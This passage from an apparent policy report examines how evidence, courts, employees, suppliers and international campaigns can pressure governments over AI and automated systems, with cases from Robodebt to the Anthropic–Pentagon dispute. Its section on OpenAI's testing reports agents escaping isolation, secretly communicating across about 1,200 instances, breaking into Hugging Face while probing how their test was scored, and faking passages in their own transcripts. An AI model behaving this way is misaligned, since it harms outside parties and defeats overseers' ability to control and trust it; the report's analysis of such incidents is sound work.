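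Evidence from a Chinese institute would be much harder for Beijing to dismiss, and one has found similar problems. In July 2025 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research institute, published tests of 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu (now Z.ai). It rated nine of them medium risk, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. But the institute anonymized most of the results, so foreign governments can't use those to press for changes to particular models.

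American results may become harder to use as well. In June 2026, US senator Ted Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026) cited reports that CAISI had been ordered to stop publishing its findings. An executive order that month had set up a classified process for measuring the cyber abilities of advanced models, and let the director of the National Security Agency decide when to share assessments with developers and researchers. CAISI still published its findings on GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 in July, including scores for American models. If the US government kept publicising the faults of Chinese models while classifying those of American ones, Hartford's complaint would become much more persuasive.

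### OpenAI's evidence against itself

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for cyber skills escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI connected it to its own agents on 20 July and said so publicly the next day. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, notes that OpenAI learned it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials and heard that they had already been cancelled. Hugging Face could show that someone had broken in, but OpenAI held the records that explained how the agents came to do it.

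Two reports followed on 26 August, a 37-page one from OpenAI and a 91-page one from two independent research groups, METR and Redwood Research (Fortune, *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face*, 2026). The independent report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), describes six days of work at OpenAI's offices. The investigators examined more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another had found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

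OpenAI's account is credible partly because a company has little reason to invent embarrassing facts about itself, though it can still leave out worse ones. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that one of the company's teams saw agents communicating and reaching the internet without permission in late May, but that the leaders who handled a related security incident in July did not grasp the significance. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure to act on several warning signs.

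#### How independent the outside report was

OpenAI set the scope of the outside investigation, which covered 26 June to 13 July and excluded both the earlier incidents during training and the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the text, though Wijk and colleagues said they had noted any removal that was important to their conclusions. METR took no payment, but it used roughly $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. The investigators also admitted that worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in had affected some of their drafting decisions, though they stood by their conclusions.

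On the forum LessWrong, a reader commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* blamed OpenAI for the restrictive terms. The reader wanted investigators to have the kind of access that the US National Transportation Safety Board has after a plane crash, and wanted the law to require it if companies refused.

Wijk and colleagues had far too much material for three people to read, so they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents that they described as often unreliable. The agents under investigation had also researched ways to alter their own transcripts, and the team found small faked passages in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. Investigators of future incidents will probably need records that the system under investigation can't change.

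The reports also left some doubt about why the attack happened, though nobody disputes the break-in itself. In July, Fortune (2026) reported that the agents had been looking for answers to their test. Wijk and colleagues concluded that they were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored, while OpenAI still listed searching for solutions online as a primary driver. A government deciding whether to wait needs to know the cause, because it determines whether further safety work would help. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants outside investigators to establish whether a developer's planned fixes would address the cause. It accepts that this could take weeks or months and suggests publishing basic facts sooner.

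None of this shows that the US government knew about the warning signs or approved the tests, but it does mean that since August 2026 officials have permitted this kind of testing while fully aware of what can go wrong.

### Yellow rain

On 13 September 1981 the US secretary of state, Alexander Haig, announced in West Berlin that he had physical evidence of toxin weapons in South-East Asia. The United States accused the Soviet Union and its allies of using poisons made by fungi in Laos and Cambodia, and later in Afghanistan. Refugees, many of them Hmong from Laos, had described aircraft dropping a yellow substance that sickened people and killed some. American officials eventually attributed more than 10,000 deaths to chemical and toxin attacks in the three countries.

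Haig's physical evidence was a leaf and stem from Cambodia, in which a university laboratory had found unusual levels of the toxins. American officials had collected few comparison samples from places without reported attacks, so they could not rule out a natural source.

Other scientists examined the yellow spots and found they were full of pollen. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, and Thomas Seeley, who studied bees at Yale, proposed that the spots were the droppings of wild honeybees, which leave their nests in large groups to defecate in flight. They went to Thailand in 1984 and were caught in a shower of bee droppings. British and US Army laboratories tested many more samples without finding the toxins, and American officials who went back to the refugees could not confirm many of the earlier accounts. UN investigators, who could not get into Laos or Cambodia, reached no firm conclusion.

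The United States has never withdrawn the accusation, and a few researchers still defend it, though most scientists who have examined the physical evidence do not. The Soviet Union could present itself as the victim of a smear even though it was running an enormous biological weapons programme that was still secret at the time. The failure of the physical evidence also hurt the refugees, because it made whatever had happened to them easier to ignore.

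The main mistake was announcing the result before a second laboratory had repeated it and before anyone had tested enough ordinary leaves. Hartford's complaint about missing comparisons is the same kind of criticism. To show that a rival's model is unusually dangerous, a tester has to run the same tests on similar models.

### Why states keep their proof secret

A government that has good evidence may still decide not to show it. *The Disclosure Dilemma* (2019), by the political scientists Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson, analyses this problem. When a government learns through an informant or an intercepted message that another state is breaking a rule, other countries may not believe the accusation without proof. But if the government shows its proof, the accused state can often work out where it came from. That state will then arrest the informant or change its codes, and the accuser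 can no longer see what it does next. Other rule-breakers also learn what to hide. The government may therefore keep quiet or make a vague accusation that persuades nobody, and the violation continues.

Carnegie and Carson argue that an international body can help if it can keep secrets. A government gives its evidence to the body in confidence, and the body's experts compare it with what they already know. They can then ask the accused state to explain itself or allow a visit. The experts can publish anything they find themselves without revealing the original tip.

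Carnegie and Carson's main evidence comes from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites. Until the early 1990s, the agency relied mostly on what governments declared. After the 1991 Gulf War exposed a secret Iraqi weapons programme, it began to use more intelligence and to protect it better. Carnegie and Carson gathered data on disclosures to the agency and examined the known cases of nuclear proliferation. They found that once the agency could protect intelligence better, states shared more of it and the number of suspected nuclear facilities fell. The fall in suspected facilities is harder to attribute to better secrecy than the increase in sharing is, because the Cold War had just ended and the agency was also gaining stronger inspection powers.

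Disclosing evidence can persuade other governments without getting inspectors into the suspected sites, as happened with North Korea. At a closed meeting in February 1993, the United States showed the IAEA's governing board satellite photographs of two suspected North Korean nuclear waste sites. The photographs convinced the board to demand a special inspection. North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, although it later suspended its withdrawal.

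Accused states can also object to confidentiality. In 2005 American officials showed the International Atomic Energy Agency documents about Iranian warhead research, which they said came from a laptop. Iran called the documents forgeries and objected that it could not have copies of all the evidence against it. Carnegie and Carson also acknowledge that governments with good intelligence services gain influence over what the international body investigates, and that secret evidence conflicts with the openness people expect of international institutions.

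#### How the dilemma changes with AI

The dilemma between disclosing evidence and protecting its source mostly disappears for open models. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 from a public website, so it had no informant to protect. The dilemma is strongest for military systems and for closed models that a government has seen only by spying.

AI adds some reasons for secrecy. A convincing demonstration that a model can break into computers may teach other people how to do it. Companies also worry about trade secrets. To protect its intellectual property, OpenAI limited how much of the agents' reasoning Wijk and colleagues could quote. In a later book, *Secrets in Global Governance* (2020), Carnegie and Carson argue that international bodies can protect commercial secrets in much the same way as they protect intelligence.

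No international body yet monitors AI as the IAEA monitors nuclear material, and inspectors from such a body would have less evidence to find. Nuclear work can leave traces in buildings and soil for years, but a government could move a model elsewhere before inspectors arrived. Barnett argues that a government could never prove it had deleted every copy of a model.

### Warning, sharing or publishing

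A government or campaign group that has evidence can warn the deploying state privately, give the evidence to a trusted body in confidence, or publish it. The table compares these options.

| | Credibility | Loss of sources | Room for retreat | Risk of spurring a race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private warning | High if the accused can check the details itself; outsiders learn nothing | High if the warning is specific, because the accused can trace it | Greatest, since it can fix the problem without admitting to it | Low among other countries; the accused may suspect a trick to slow it down |
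| Confidential transfer | Depends on the body's experts and on whether governments trust them | Low if the body is secure | Considerable until the body reports its findings | Moderate, because member governments may learn what the system can do |
| Publication | High if others can repeat the finding, low if the accuser withholds the proof | High for intelligence, none for tests of open models | Least, since any change looks like giving in | Highest, because every rival learns what is possible |

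A private warning is often riskier for a source than it looks, because it keeps the evidence from the public but gives it to the party best able to identify the leak. Such a warning works best when the accuser can describe a fault without revealing how it found out, for example by suggesting a test that the accused can run.

A private warning also does little to reduce a government's fear of its rivals, because it reaches only one government. A trusted body could show the same evidence to both rival governments. Publishing the evidence would reach both too, but their generals, legislators and voters would also learn what the system can do, which may raise F, the loss from coming second. When the evidence reveals a powerful ability, the accuser can publish the weakness and leave out the technique.

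Private and public disclosure can be combined, as they are in software security. Researchers who find a flaw usually tell the company first and give it a deadline before they publish. Google's Project Zero, a team that searches for such flaws, normally allows 90 days. The deadline gives the company time to fix the problem quietly and a reason not to ignore it. The same approach could work for an unsafe AI system that a government permits or buys from a company. It would suit a secret military system less well, because the government could use the time to hide the evidence, and a public deadline might make it afraid of seeming to yield.

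### What makes evidence usable

Attribution has to connect the harm to a particular system and then to a government's decision. The Hugging Face reports establish the first connection very well, because OpenAI admitted it and outsiders saw the records. The connection to the US government is much weaker and rests on what officials have allowed since. The officers who described Lavender, by contrast, tied the system directly to the army but had no software to show. An accuser who has established only one connection should say so, or the government will use the missing one to reject the whole accusation.

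Independence depends on who controlled access to the evidence as well as who paid for the work. METR accepted no fee, but OpenAI chose the dates and could edit the text. CAISI controls its own tests, but it answers to a government that is competing with the companies CAISI examines. The most persuasive evidence against a state probably comes from one of its own institutions, followed by a country with no serious stake in the AI race. An accuser without either can at least ask a second laboratory to repeat the work before announcing the findings.

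For others to reproduce a test, the report must state exactly which version of the model was tested, what safeguards it had and how the test was run, because small choices can affect the result. CAISI found Kimi K2 Thinking, an earlier Moonshot model, highly censored in Chinese but relatively uncensored in English, Spanish and Arabic. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% on a benchmark for software attacks in CAISI's own assessment and 24% in the joint assessment with Britain about two weeks later. Such a gap wouldn't change any conclusion, but a critic could present it as incompetence if CAISI had claimed more precision. CAISI could also meet part of Hartford's objection by releasing its private benchmarks once it no longer uses them.

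Outsiders also have to understand the harm. CAISI summarises models' abilities on a scale where 400 points means a tenfold increase in the odds of solving a task, which will mean little to most legislators. They can easily grasp that a model answered 94% of malicious requests, or that a hijacked agent gave away someone's password. But a vivid harm can get attention before anyone has checked the evidence. The 1981 "yellow rain" accusation, that poison was falling from the sky, was easy to understand and spread around the world before anyone suggested that the substance was bee droppings.

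## Pressure from voters, courts, employees and suppliers

Governments depend on voters, courts, employees and suppliers at home, who can use public evidence against an automated system and have already stopped several. The most complete cases concern public services, where the software was usually much simpler than today's AI, but they still show how a government responds when its own citizens object.

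### Protest: England's exam algorithm

In March 2020, early in the Covid-19 pandemic, the British government cancelled that summer's school exams in England. Ofqual, the exams regulator, asked teachers to estimate each pupil's grades and to rank the pupils in each subject. For larger classes, it ignored the estimates and used a statistical model to predict how many of each grade the school would have received, based on the school's past results and the current pupils' earlier attainment. It then gave out those grades in the order of the teachers' ranking. The model was a fixed formula, not machine learning. Its obvious fault was that an excellent pupil was unlikely to get a top grade if the school had no recent ones.

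Pupils received their A-level results, which decide university places, on 13 August. About 39% of the grades were lower than the teachers' estimates. Ofqual had kept the estimates for very small classes, which are more common in private schools. The share of A and A* grades rose by 4.7 percentage points at private schools and by about 2 at comprehensives. Pupils demonstrated outside the Department for Education, some prepared to sue, and MPs from the governing party complained. On 15 August the education secretary, Gavin Williamson, promised "no U-turn, no change". On 17 August he dropped the model and gave pupils their teachers' estimates wherever these were higher.

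The government gave in after four days partly because everyone affected got the bad news on the same morning. Ministers could also use teachers' estimates instead, and they had seen Scotland abandon a similar system two days before the English results. No rival country gained anything when England changed its grades, so F, the loss from coming second, was zero. Dropping the model did cause problems, because the share of A and A* grades rose from about a quarter in 2019 to well over a third, and universities had to find room for many more students who now met their offers.

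Parliament's education committee warned in July that the grading system could be unfair to some pupils, but ministers went ahead with it. The fault in the formula became a political problem only when it affected individual pupils' grades.

### Courts: SyRI and Robodebt

Courts act more slowly than street protests, but they can help people whom most voters never notice. From 2014, Dutch law let government bodies combine records on work, tax, benefits, debts and housing in a system called System Risk Indication (SyRI). The software flagged people whose records suggested welfare or tax fraud, and officials could investigate them. Municipalities used it mainly in poorer neighbourhoods. Civil-rights groups sued in March 2018, and the country's largest trade union joined them.

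Nobody outside the government could tell whether SyRI used machine learning. The state said it used a simple decision tree, but kept the risk model secret so that fraudsters could not adapt to it. On 5 February 2020 the District Court of The Hague ruled that the law behind SyRI breached the right to private life in the European Convention on Human Rights. The court accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim, but found the system too opaque to justify the intrusion. The state had to justify that intrusion and could not do so without showing how the system worked, so secrecy, which usually protects a government from critics who can't inspect its software, weakened its case.

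The government announced in April 2020 that it would not appeal. It had little to lose, since the newspaper *de Volkskrant* had reported in 2019 that SyRI had found no new fraud. The ruling also left it free to try again with a different law. In 2024 the Dutch Senate approved a bill, nicknamed "Super SyRI" by critics, that widened powers to share and analyse data about citizens.

#### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme did far more damage before it ended. The government wanted to recover welfare payments from people who had earned more than they declared. It began comparing recipients' declarations with tax records in 2015, then automated the process in 2016 and removed most human checks. Tax records showed annual income, but welfare payments depended on income in each fortnight, so the system divided the annual figure by 26.

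If someone earned A$13,000 in half a year of work and was unemployed for the other half, the system averaged this to A$500 for every fortnight, including those when the person had earned nothing and was entitled to the full benefit. It could then calculate a debt that did not exist. People who disputed the debt had to find payslips that were sometimes years old. The system did not use machine learning. Government lawyers had advised in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging income in this way was not consistent with the law.

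The Australian press was widely reporting complaints by January 2017. That March a member of the tribunal that hears welfare appeals ruled against the method. The government did not appeal, so the question did not reach a court whose ruling would have bound it. When Madeleine Masterton, a nurse, sued in early 2019, officials wiped her debt. In November 2019 the government conceded in the Federal Court that the debt of a second plaintiff, Deanna Amato, was invalid, eight days after announcing that it would no longer rely on averaging alone.

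By then the automated scheme had run for more than three years. In 2020 the government promised to refund A$721 million on 470,000 debts. It later agreed to pay A$112 million in compensation and, in 2025, another A$475 million. A royal commission heard from the mothers of two young men who had killed themselves after receiving debt notices. The commission concluded in 2023 that the scheme had been "neither fair nor legal".

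Robodebt lasted longer than the exam algorithm, even though the evidence against it was no weaker and anyone with a calculator could check it. One reason was that the letters arrived one household at a time and went to people with little money or influence. The government was also counting on more than a billion dollars in savings, and it could end an awkward lawsuit by cancelling one debt. That would not end a class action, which lawyers announced two months before the government gave way. Britain, the Netherlands and Australia all have elections and independent courts, so these cases can't show what would happen in a state without them.

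### Employees: Google and Project Maven

Unlike Robodebt or the exam model, Project Maven used machine learning. The Pentagon set it up in April 2017 to find objects such as vehicles in drone footage that analysts had no time to watch, and it hired Google to help. Many Google employees learned of this only in March 2018, when the technology site Gizmodo reported it. More than 3,000 signed a letter asking the company to cancel the contract and never to build "warfare technology", and about a dozen resigned. They objected mainly to taking part in war at all, and had no test showing that the software was unreliable.

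On 1 June 2018 Google told its staff that it would not renew the contract when it expired the following year. A week later it published principles that ruled out AI for weapons. In three months the employees had obtained most of what they asked for.

They gained nothing from the Pentagon, which gave the work to other companies. Palantir, a data-analysis firm, became the main supplier, and by 2025 its Maven contract had a ceiling of about $1.3 billion. Press reports had valued Google's part at $9 million or more. Croxton (2026) reports in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* that Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" systems that the military used to analyse data. There is little public evidence that Google's departure slowed the programme.

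The change at Google did not last either. In February 2025 the company dropped its pledge on weapons. In May 2026 it was one of seven companies that agreed to put their AI on the Pentagon's classified networks, according to the German broadcaster DW.

### A supplier: Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic was in a stronger position than Google had been, because the military already relied on Claude for classified work. In autumn 2025 the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and make Claude available to the military "for all lawful uses". The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes what happened next.

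Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably, and that AI allowed kinds of surveillance that lawmakers had not foreseen. His evidence came from the company's own training and testing. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing the two limits, because it could not see how the military used Claude and could not alter or shut down a model after handing it over.

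On 24 February 2026 the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic three days to agree or be declared a supply-chain risk, which would shut it out of military contracts. He also warned that he might use the Defense Production Act, a law that can compel companies to supply the government, to get Claude without the restrictions. These threats contradict each other, because one treats the company as a danger to national security and the other as essential to it.

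Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth then announced the designation and told military contractors to end all business with the company, including work unrelated to defence. The Pentagon gave itself six months to find a replacement.

#### The government's case

Officials denied wanting to do what Anthropic prohibited. The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said in February that mass surveillance of Americans was illegal and that the department did not want autonomous weapons that operated without human involvement, the local radio station WFMD reported. The administration objected to letting a supplier decide. The acting attorney general, Todd Blanche, said that operational control belonged to the president and the department, "not a tech company", according to MeriTalk.

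Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, makes a similar argument for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but he thinks commanders can't be sure a vital system will work when they need it if the supplier keeps control over its lawful uses. Emil Michael, the official who negotiated with Anthropic, said the company had once suggested that the military would have to call it in real time for an exception to its limits. If that is accurate, his alarm is understandable.

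This is a good reason for the Pentagon to buy from someone else, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help it do so. But it does not justify making a company that sells printers to the army stop using Claude in its own offices.

#### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws, and the company challenged each designation in a separate court. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin blocked the measures in March and ruled against the government on 27 August. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism. By then the government had largely abandoned its claim that Anthropic could tamper with Claude after delivery. Lin also noted that Michael had emailed Amodei the day after the formal designation to say that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

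On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that Lin's case depended on a law about sabotage by an "adversary", while the law before the appeals court covers "any person". The majority held that a supplier could be a risk without intending harm. It feared "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during military operations, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). It also concluded that Hegseth had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of the company's views on AI safety.

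The majority's evidence was thin. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) describes two parts of it, Claude's refusals to answer researchers' questions at one agency and Anthropic's statement that a possible military operation would break its terms. Lin also considered what seem to be the same refusals, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. She found that the agency had been using the ordinary commercial version of Claude and that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem. She also found it undisputed that Amodei had told the Pentagon he had no objection to the one military use that someone at Anthropic had questioned.

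On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to grant the request because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Meanwhile the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and contracts, but Lin's ruling against the wider bans still stands. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (2026), in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, points out that the government had to win only one of the two cases to create risks for contractors who rely on Claude.

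### Whether a refusal constrains the state

Anthropic's refusal delayed the Pentagon. In February it was unclear whether any rival would replace Anthropic on the terms it had refused. A senior official was confident that OpenAI and Google would accept "all lawful use", but people familiar with the talks were less sure, according to Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026). By 1 May both had agreed to what the Pentagon called "lawful operational use", along with Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Nvidia, SpaceX and the start-up Reflection.

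The Pentagon took longer to remove Claude than to sign the contracts. Hegseth's deadline was the end of August, but Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reported in September that the department was still moving its classified work to other models. The department stopped all use eight months after the designation, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*. Sources told the BBC that the Pentagon was using Claude for intelligence and for operations against Iran until the week before the halt was announced. Prensa Libre's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic*, which carries the BBC's report in Spanish, says that Claude was built into Maven, the programme Google had left in 2018. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official, said that systems like these were not "plug and play".

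So the refusal mostly changed the supplier, as in 2018, though this time the change was slower and much more public. Nothing published so far shows that either of Anthropic's limits prevented a particular use of Claude. The dispute did lead the Pentagon to say publicly that it did not want to do either of the things Anthropic had ruled out, and critics can quote that statement if it later does either.

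Anthropic says that the designation it received for its refusal cost it billions of dollars in lost business, and Lin concluded that officials had wanted to make a public example of it. Other suppliers will have noticed how it was treated. Retired senior officers and employees of OpenAI and Google filed briefs supporting Anthropic, but OpenAI and Google still signed with the Pentagon. Courts can protect a supplier from some kinds of punishment, but they can't make a government keep buying from it. Lin (2026) wrote in her March injunction that the Pentagon remained free to move to other AI providers.

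A refusal would have more force if every capable supplier made the same one, but even that might not last. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (Grogan, 2026) argues that open-weight models give governments more control than commercial ones, because no company can withdraw a model once the government holds a copy. Grogan overstates how far open models have caught up with commercial ones, but a government that could manage with a slightly older model would no longer need a supplier's consent.

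Congress could bar the military from using AI for mass surveillance of Americans or for killing without human control. Unlike Anthropic's contract, such a law would cover every supplier and the Pentagon's own software.

### Calls to slow frontier AI

People who want to slow frontier AI face a similar problem, because a company that pauses alone may lose customers to a competitor. The AI employees who petitioned the US government in July 2026 therefore asked for an industry-wide slowdown, in a letter called *Pacing the Frontier*.

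#### What voters say

Polls suggest that many Americans would support a pause in AI development, although support depends on how the question is worded. In April 2023 the polling company YouGov told people that more than 1,000 technology leaders had called for a pause because of "profound risks to society and humanity". About 60% then said they would support a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development. Rethink Priorities, a research group, used more neutral wording in *US public opinion of AI policy and risk* (2023) and estimated that 51% would support a pause and 25% would oppose one.

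Roussel and colleagues cite a poll by the Future of Life Institute, in which 64% of Americans thought developers should not build superintelligence until they could show it was safe and controllable. This figure includes people who thought nobody should ever build it. The institute's own campaign gives it an interest in the result.

In a 2025 Gallup survey, 80% of respondents wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, while 9% preferred faster development with fewer rules. But about four in five also thought it important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. None of these questions measured how long a delay people would accept if China kept developing AI, which is how the administration sees the choice.

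These polls also predate the incidents of 2026, which may have changed some minds. Even a large majority puts little pressure on a president if few people base their vote on the issue. The pupils who protested in 2020 were a small minority of the public, but that week they cared about their cause more than almost anything else.

#### Congress and the president

Some members of Congress have proposed binding measures. In September 2025 the Republican senator Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill that would make companies submit their most advanced systems to the Department of Energy for evaluation before deploying them, and would fine those that did not comply at least $1 million a day. That December Senator Bernie Sanders called for a moratorium on building new data centres for AI, which would slow the whole industry by limiting its computing power. Neither proposal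 had become law by September 2026.

Trump ruled out "putting on brakes" in September 2026 mainly because of competition with China. The argument is that if the United States slowed down alone, it would give up its lead, and Chinese companies could still build the systems that Americans feared. This is the high-r case in the decision rule, and anyone who thinks China would carry on has reason to take the argument seriously.

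The administration also suspects the motives of companies that warn about their own products. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of spreading fear to get regulations that suited it. Large companies can afford to comply with rules that would ruin smaller competitors, though this doesn't explain why their employees would ask for a slowdown that could reduce the value of their shares.

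The administration is willing to impose some restrictions. In June 2026 it forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 over a specific way of getting round the model's safeguards. It seems more willing to act on a particular fault in one system than on a general warning about all of them, so critics who can identify such a fault have a better chance of persuading it than those who ask it to slow the industry down.

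#### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). The accord covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company, and Trump said he would appoint someone to oversee it. He called it "morally binding", but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it. Anthropic signed four days after losing its appeal over the Pentagon's designation.

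The employees had asked for a slower pace and the senators for compulsory testing, but the accord provides neither. In it, the industry promises to check its own work with some outside help. It is also hard to say how much the campaigners influenced the accord. Trump signed it after months of petitions and hearings, but also after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face and an Australian government website, and the companies had reasons to prefer a voluntary accord to a law.

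The outside auditors may be the most useful part. They could see warning signs like those OpenAI's leaders missed before the Hugging Face attack, and their reports would be better evidence than outsiders have usually had. This would help voters and legislators only if the auditors could publish their findings.

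## Pressure from other governments and international campaigns

Domestic pressure depends on people who can vote, sue, resign or refuse to sell. Where a government can ignore those people, its critics may look for help abroad. They send evidence to organisations in other countries, which persuade their own governments or an international body to put pressure on the first government. *Activists Beyond Borders* (1998), by the political scientists Margaret Keck and Kathryn Sikkink, calls this the "boomerang" pattern.

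### How the boomerang works

One of Keck and Sikkink's main examples is Argentina after the military coup of 1976. The security forces abducted and killed thousands of people, and the courts did almost nothing for their families. Argentine human rights groups took testimony to Amnesty International and the US Congress. The United States cut military aid, and in 1978 it blocked financing for a hydroelectric project until the junta agreed to admit investigators from the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights. Far fewer people disappeared after that. Keck and Sikkink give foreign pressure much of the credit, although by then the army had also crushed the guerrilla groups it claimed to be fighting.

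Margaret Keck and Kathryn Sikkink argued in *Activists Beyond Borders* (1998) that international campaigns do best when the harm is physical, the victims are vulnerable and a short chain of causes leads to someone responsible. The target must also need something from outside, such as loans, or care what other countries think of it. Software that picks the wrong person to bomb fits this description much better than a frontier model that might cause a disaster in two years, which has no victims yet and whose chain of causes experts dispute.

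Allies can withhold military or technical cooperation, and trading partners can attach conditions to market access. Trade conditions seem to work better when they are enforceable. Emilie Hafner-Burton found in *Trading Human Rights* (2005) that repression tended to fall after governments joined trade agreements that tied benefits to human rights, but not after they joined agreements that only stated principles. UN bodies have little to withhold, but other institutions may act on their verdicts. James Lebovic and Erik Voeten reported in *The Cost of Shame* (2009) that the World Bank and other multilateral lenders committed less money to countries that the UN Commission on Human Rights had condemned, although individual donor governments generally did not.

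In the decision rule, all of these raise K, the political penalty for deploying. Foreign governments, unlike domestic critics, can also promise to hold back their own systems, which lowers r, the chance that a rival goes first.

### Research on naming and shaming

Campaign groups and UN bodies often have no means of pressure except publicity. In *Sticks and Stones* (2008), Hafner-Burton used data on 145 countries from 1975 to 2000 to examine how governments behaved after public criticism by the UN Commission on Human Rights, Amnesty International and Western news magazines. Criticized governments often improved political rights, but they seldom reduced killings, torture and disappearances, and some increased them.

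She offered two explanations. A government may find it easier to change an election law than to control every police station, and some leaders may use violence to win back the power they lose by allowing an election. The second is a warning for anyone campaigning against a particular AI system, because the government could restrict that system and move the work to one that outsiders can't see.

Matthew Krain found a more hopeful result in *J'accuse!* (2012). He studied genocides and politicides (mass killings of political opponents) under way between 1976 and 2008, and compared their severity with how much criticism the perpetrators received. Killing became less severe after criticism by Amnesty International, the media of richer countries and the UN commission.

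The two findings can both be true. Krain looked only at governments committing the worst crimes. Such governments attract enormous attention and may fear foreign intervention, while Hafner-Burton's sample was mostly ordinary repressive states. Both studies were also complicated by the fact that critics don't choose their targets at random. Critics tend to name countries where abuse is getting worse, which can make criticism look harmful, but mass killing also tends to subside from its peak without outside help, which can make criticism look useful.

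*Shaming and Blaming* (2012), by Amanda Murdie and David Davis, comes closest to testing the boomerang pattern. It uses data on criticism of governments by more than 400 human rights organisations. Governments were more likely to improve when the organisations also had a presence inside the country, or when foreign governments and other outsiders joined in. Criticism by campaigners abroad had much less effect on its own.

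None of this research concerns AI, and it probably makes pressure on military systems look more promising than it is. A government that stops torturing prisoners doesn't fall behind a rival that continues, so the human rights studies mostly cover cases in which F, the loss from coming second, is close to zero.

### Friends, rivals and backlash

Rochelle Terman argues in *The Geopolitics of Shaming* (2023) that the effect of criticism depends on who makes it. A rival loses little by condemning a government, and the government expects hostility from that rival whatever it does. A friend risks a valuable relationship by speaking up, so its criticism is more believable and the government has more to lose by ignoring it. But friends prefer to keep quiet, so most criticism comes from the countries a government is least likely to listen to.

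Terman and Voeten's *The Relational Politics of Shaming* (2018) analysed tens of thousands of recommendations from the Universal Periodic Review, in which UN members examine one another's human rights records and each government says which recommendations it accepts. Governments were more lenient towards their strategic partners, but they accepted partners' recommendations more often than substantially identical ones from other countries. Accepting a recommendation is easy, and the study doesn't show that governments carried out the ones they accepted.

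Jack Snyder's *Backlash Against Human Rights Shaming* (2020) describes how criticism can do harm. People may hear criticism of their government as contempt for themselves, and leaders who would lose from reform can use the resulting anger to recruit followers. If those leaders build movements and institutions around it, the resistance may outlast the campaign that provoked it. In a case Keck and Sikkink had already described, missionaries in colonial Kenya campaigned against female circumcision in the 1920s and helped turn it into a symbol of Kikuyu nationalism. The campaign against footbinding in China did much better, partly because Chinese reformers took it up for patriotic reasons of their own.

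Governments can deliberately encourage backlash against foreign criticism. In *Hostile Forces* (2022), Jamie Gruffydd-Jones shows that Chinese state media often publicise American criticism of China's human rights record, because readers may defend their government when a rival attacks it.

Sikkink defended human rights campaigns against sceptics in *Evidence for Hope* (2017). She argued that monitors now look harder and count more kinds of abuse, so the data can hide real improvement. She also disputed the idea that the West imposes human rights, since Latin American governments and activists did much to establish them. A minister can denounce foreign meddling on television and quietly change the policy a year later, so public defiance doesn't prove that a campaign has failed. Snyder's argument is more convincing about who should deliver criticism than as a general case against it, because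 local reformers often ask for outside help and may know better than a scholar whether it will hurt them.

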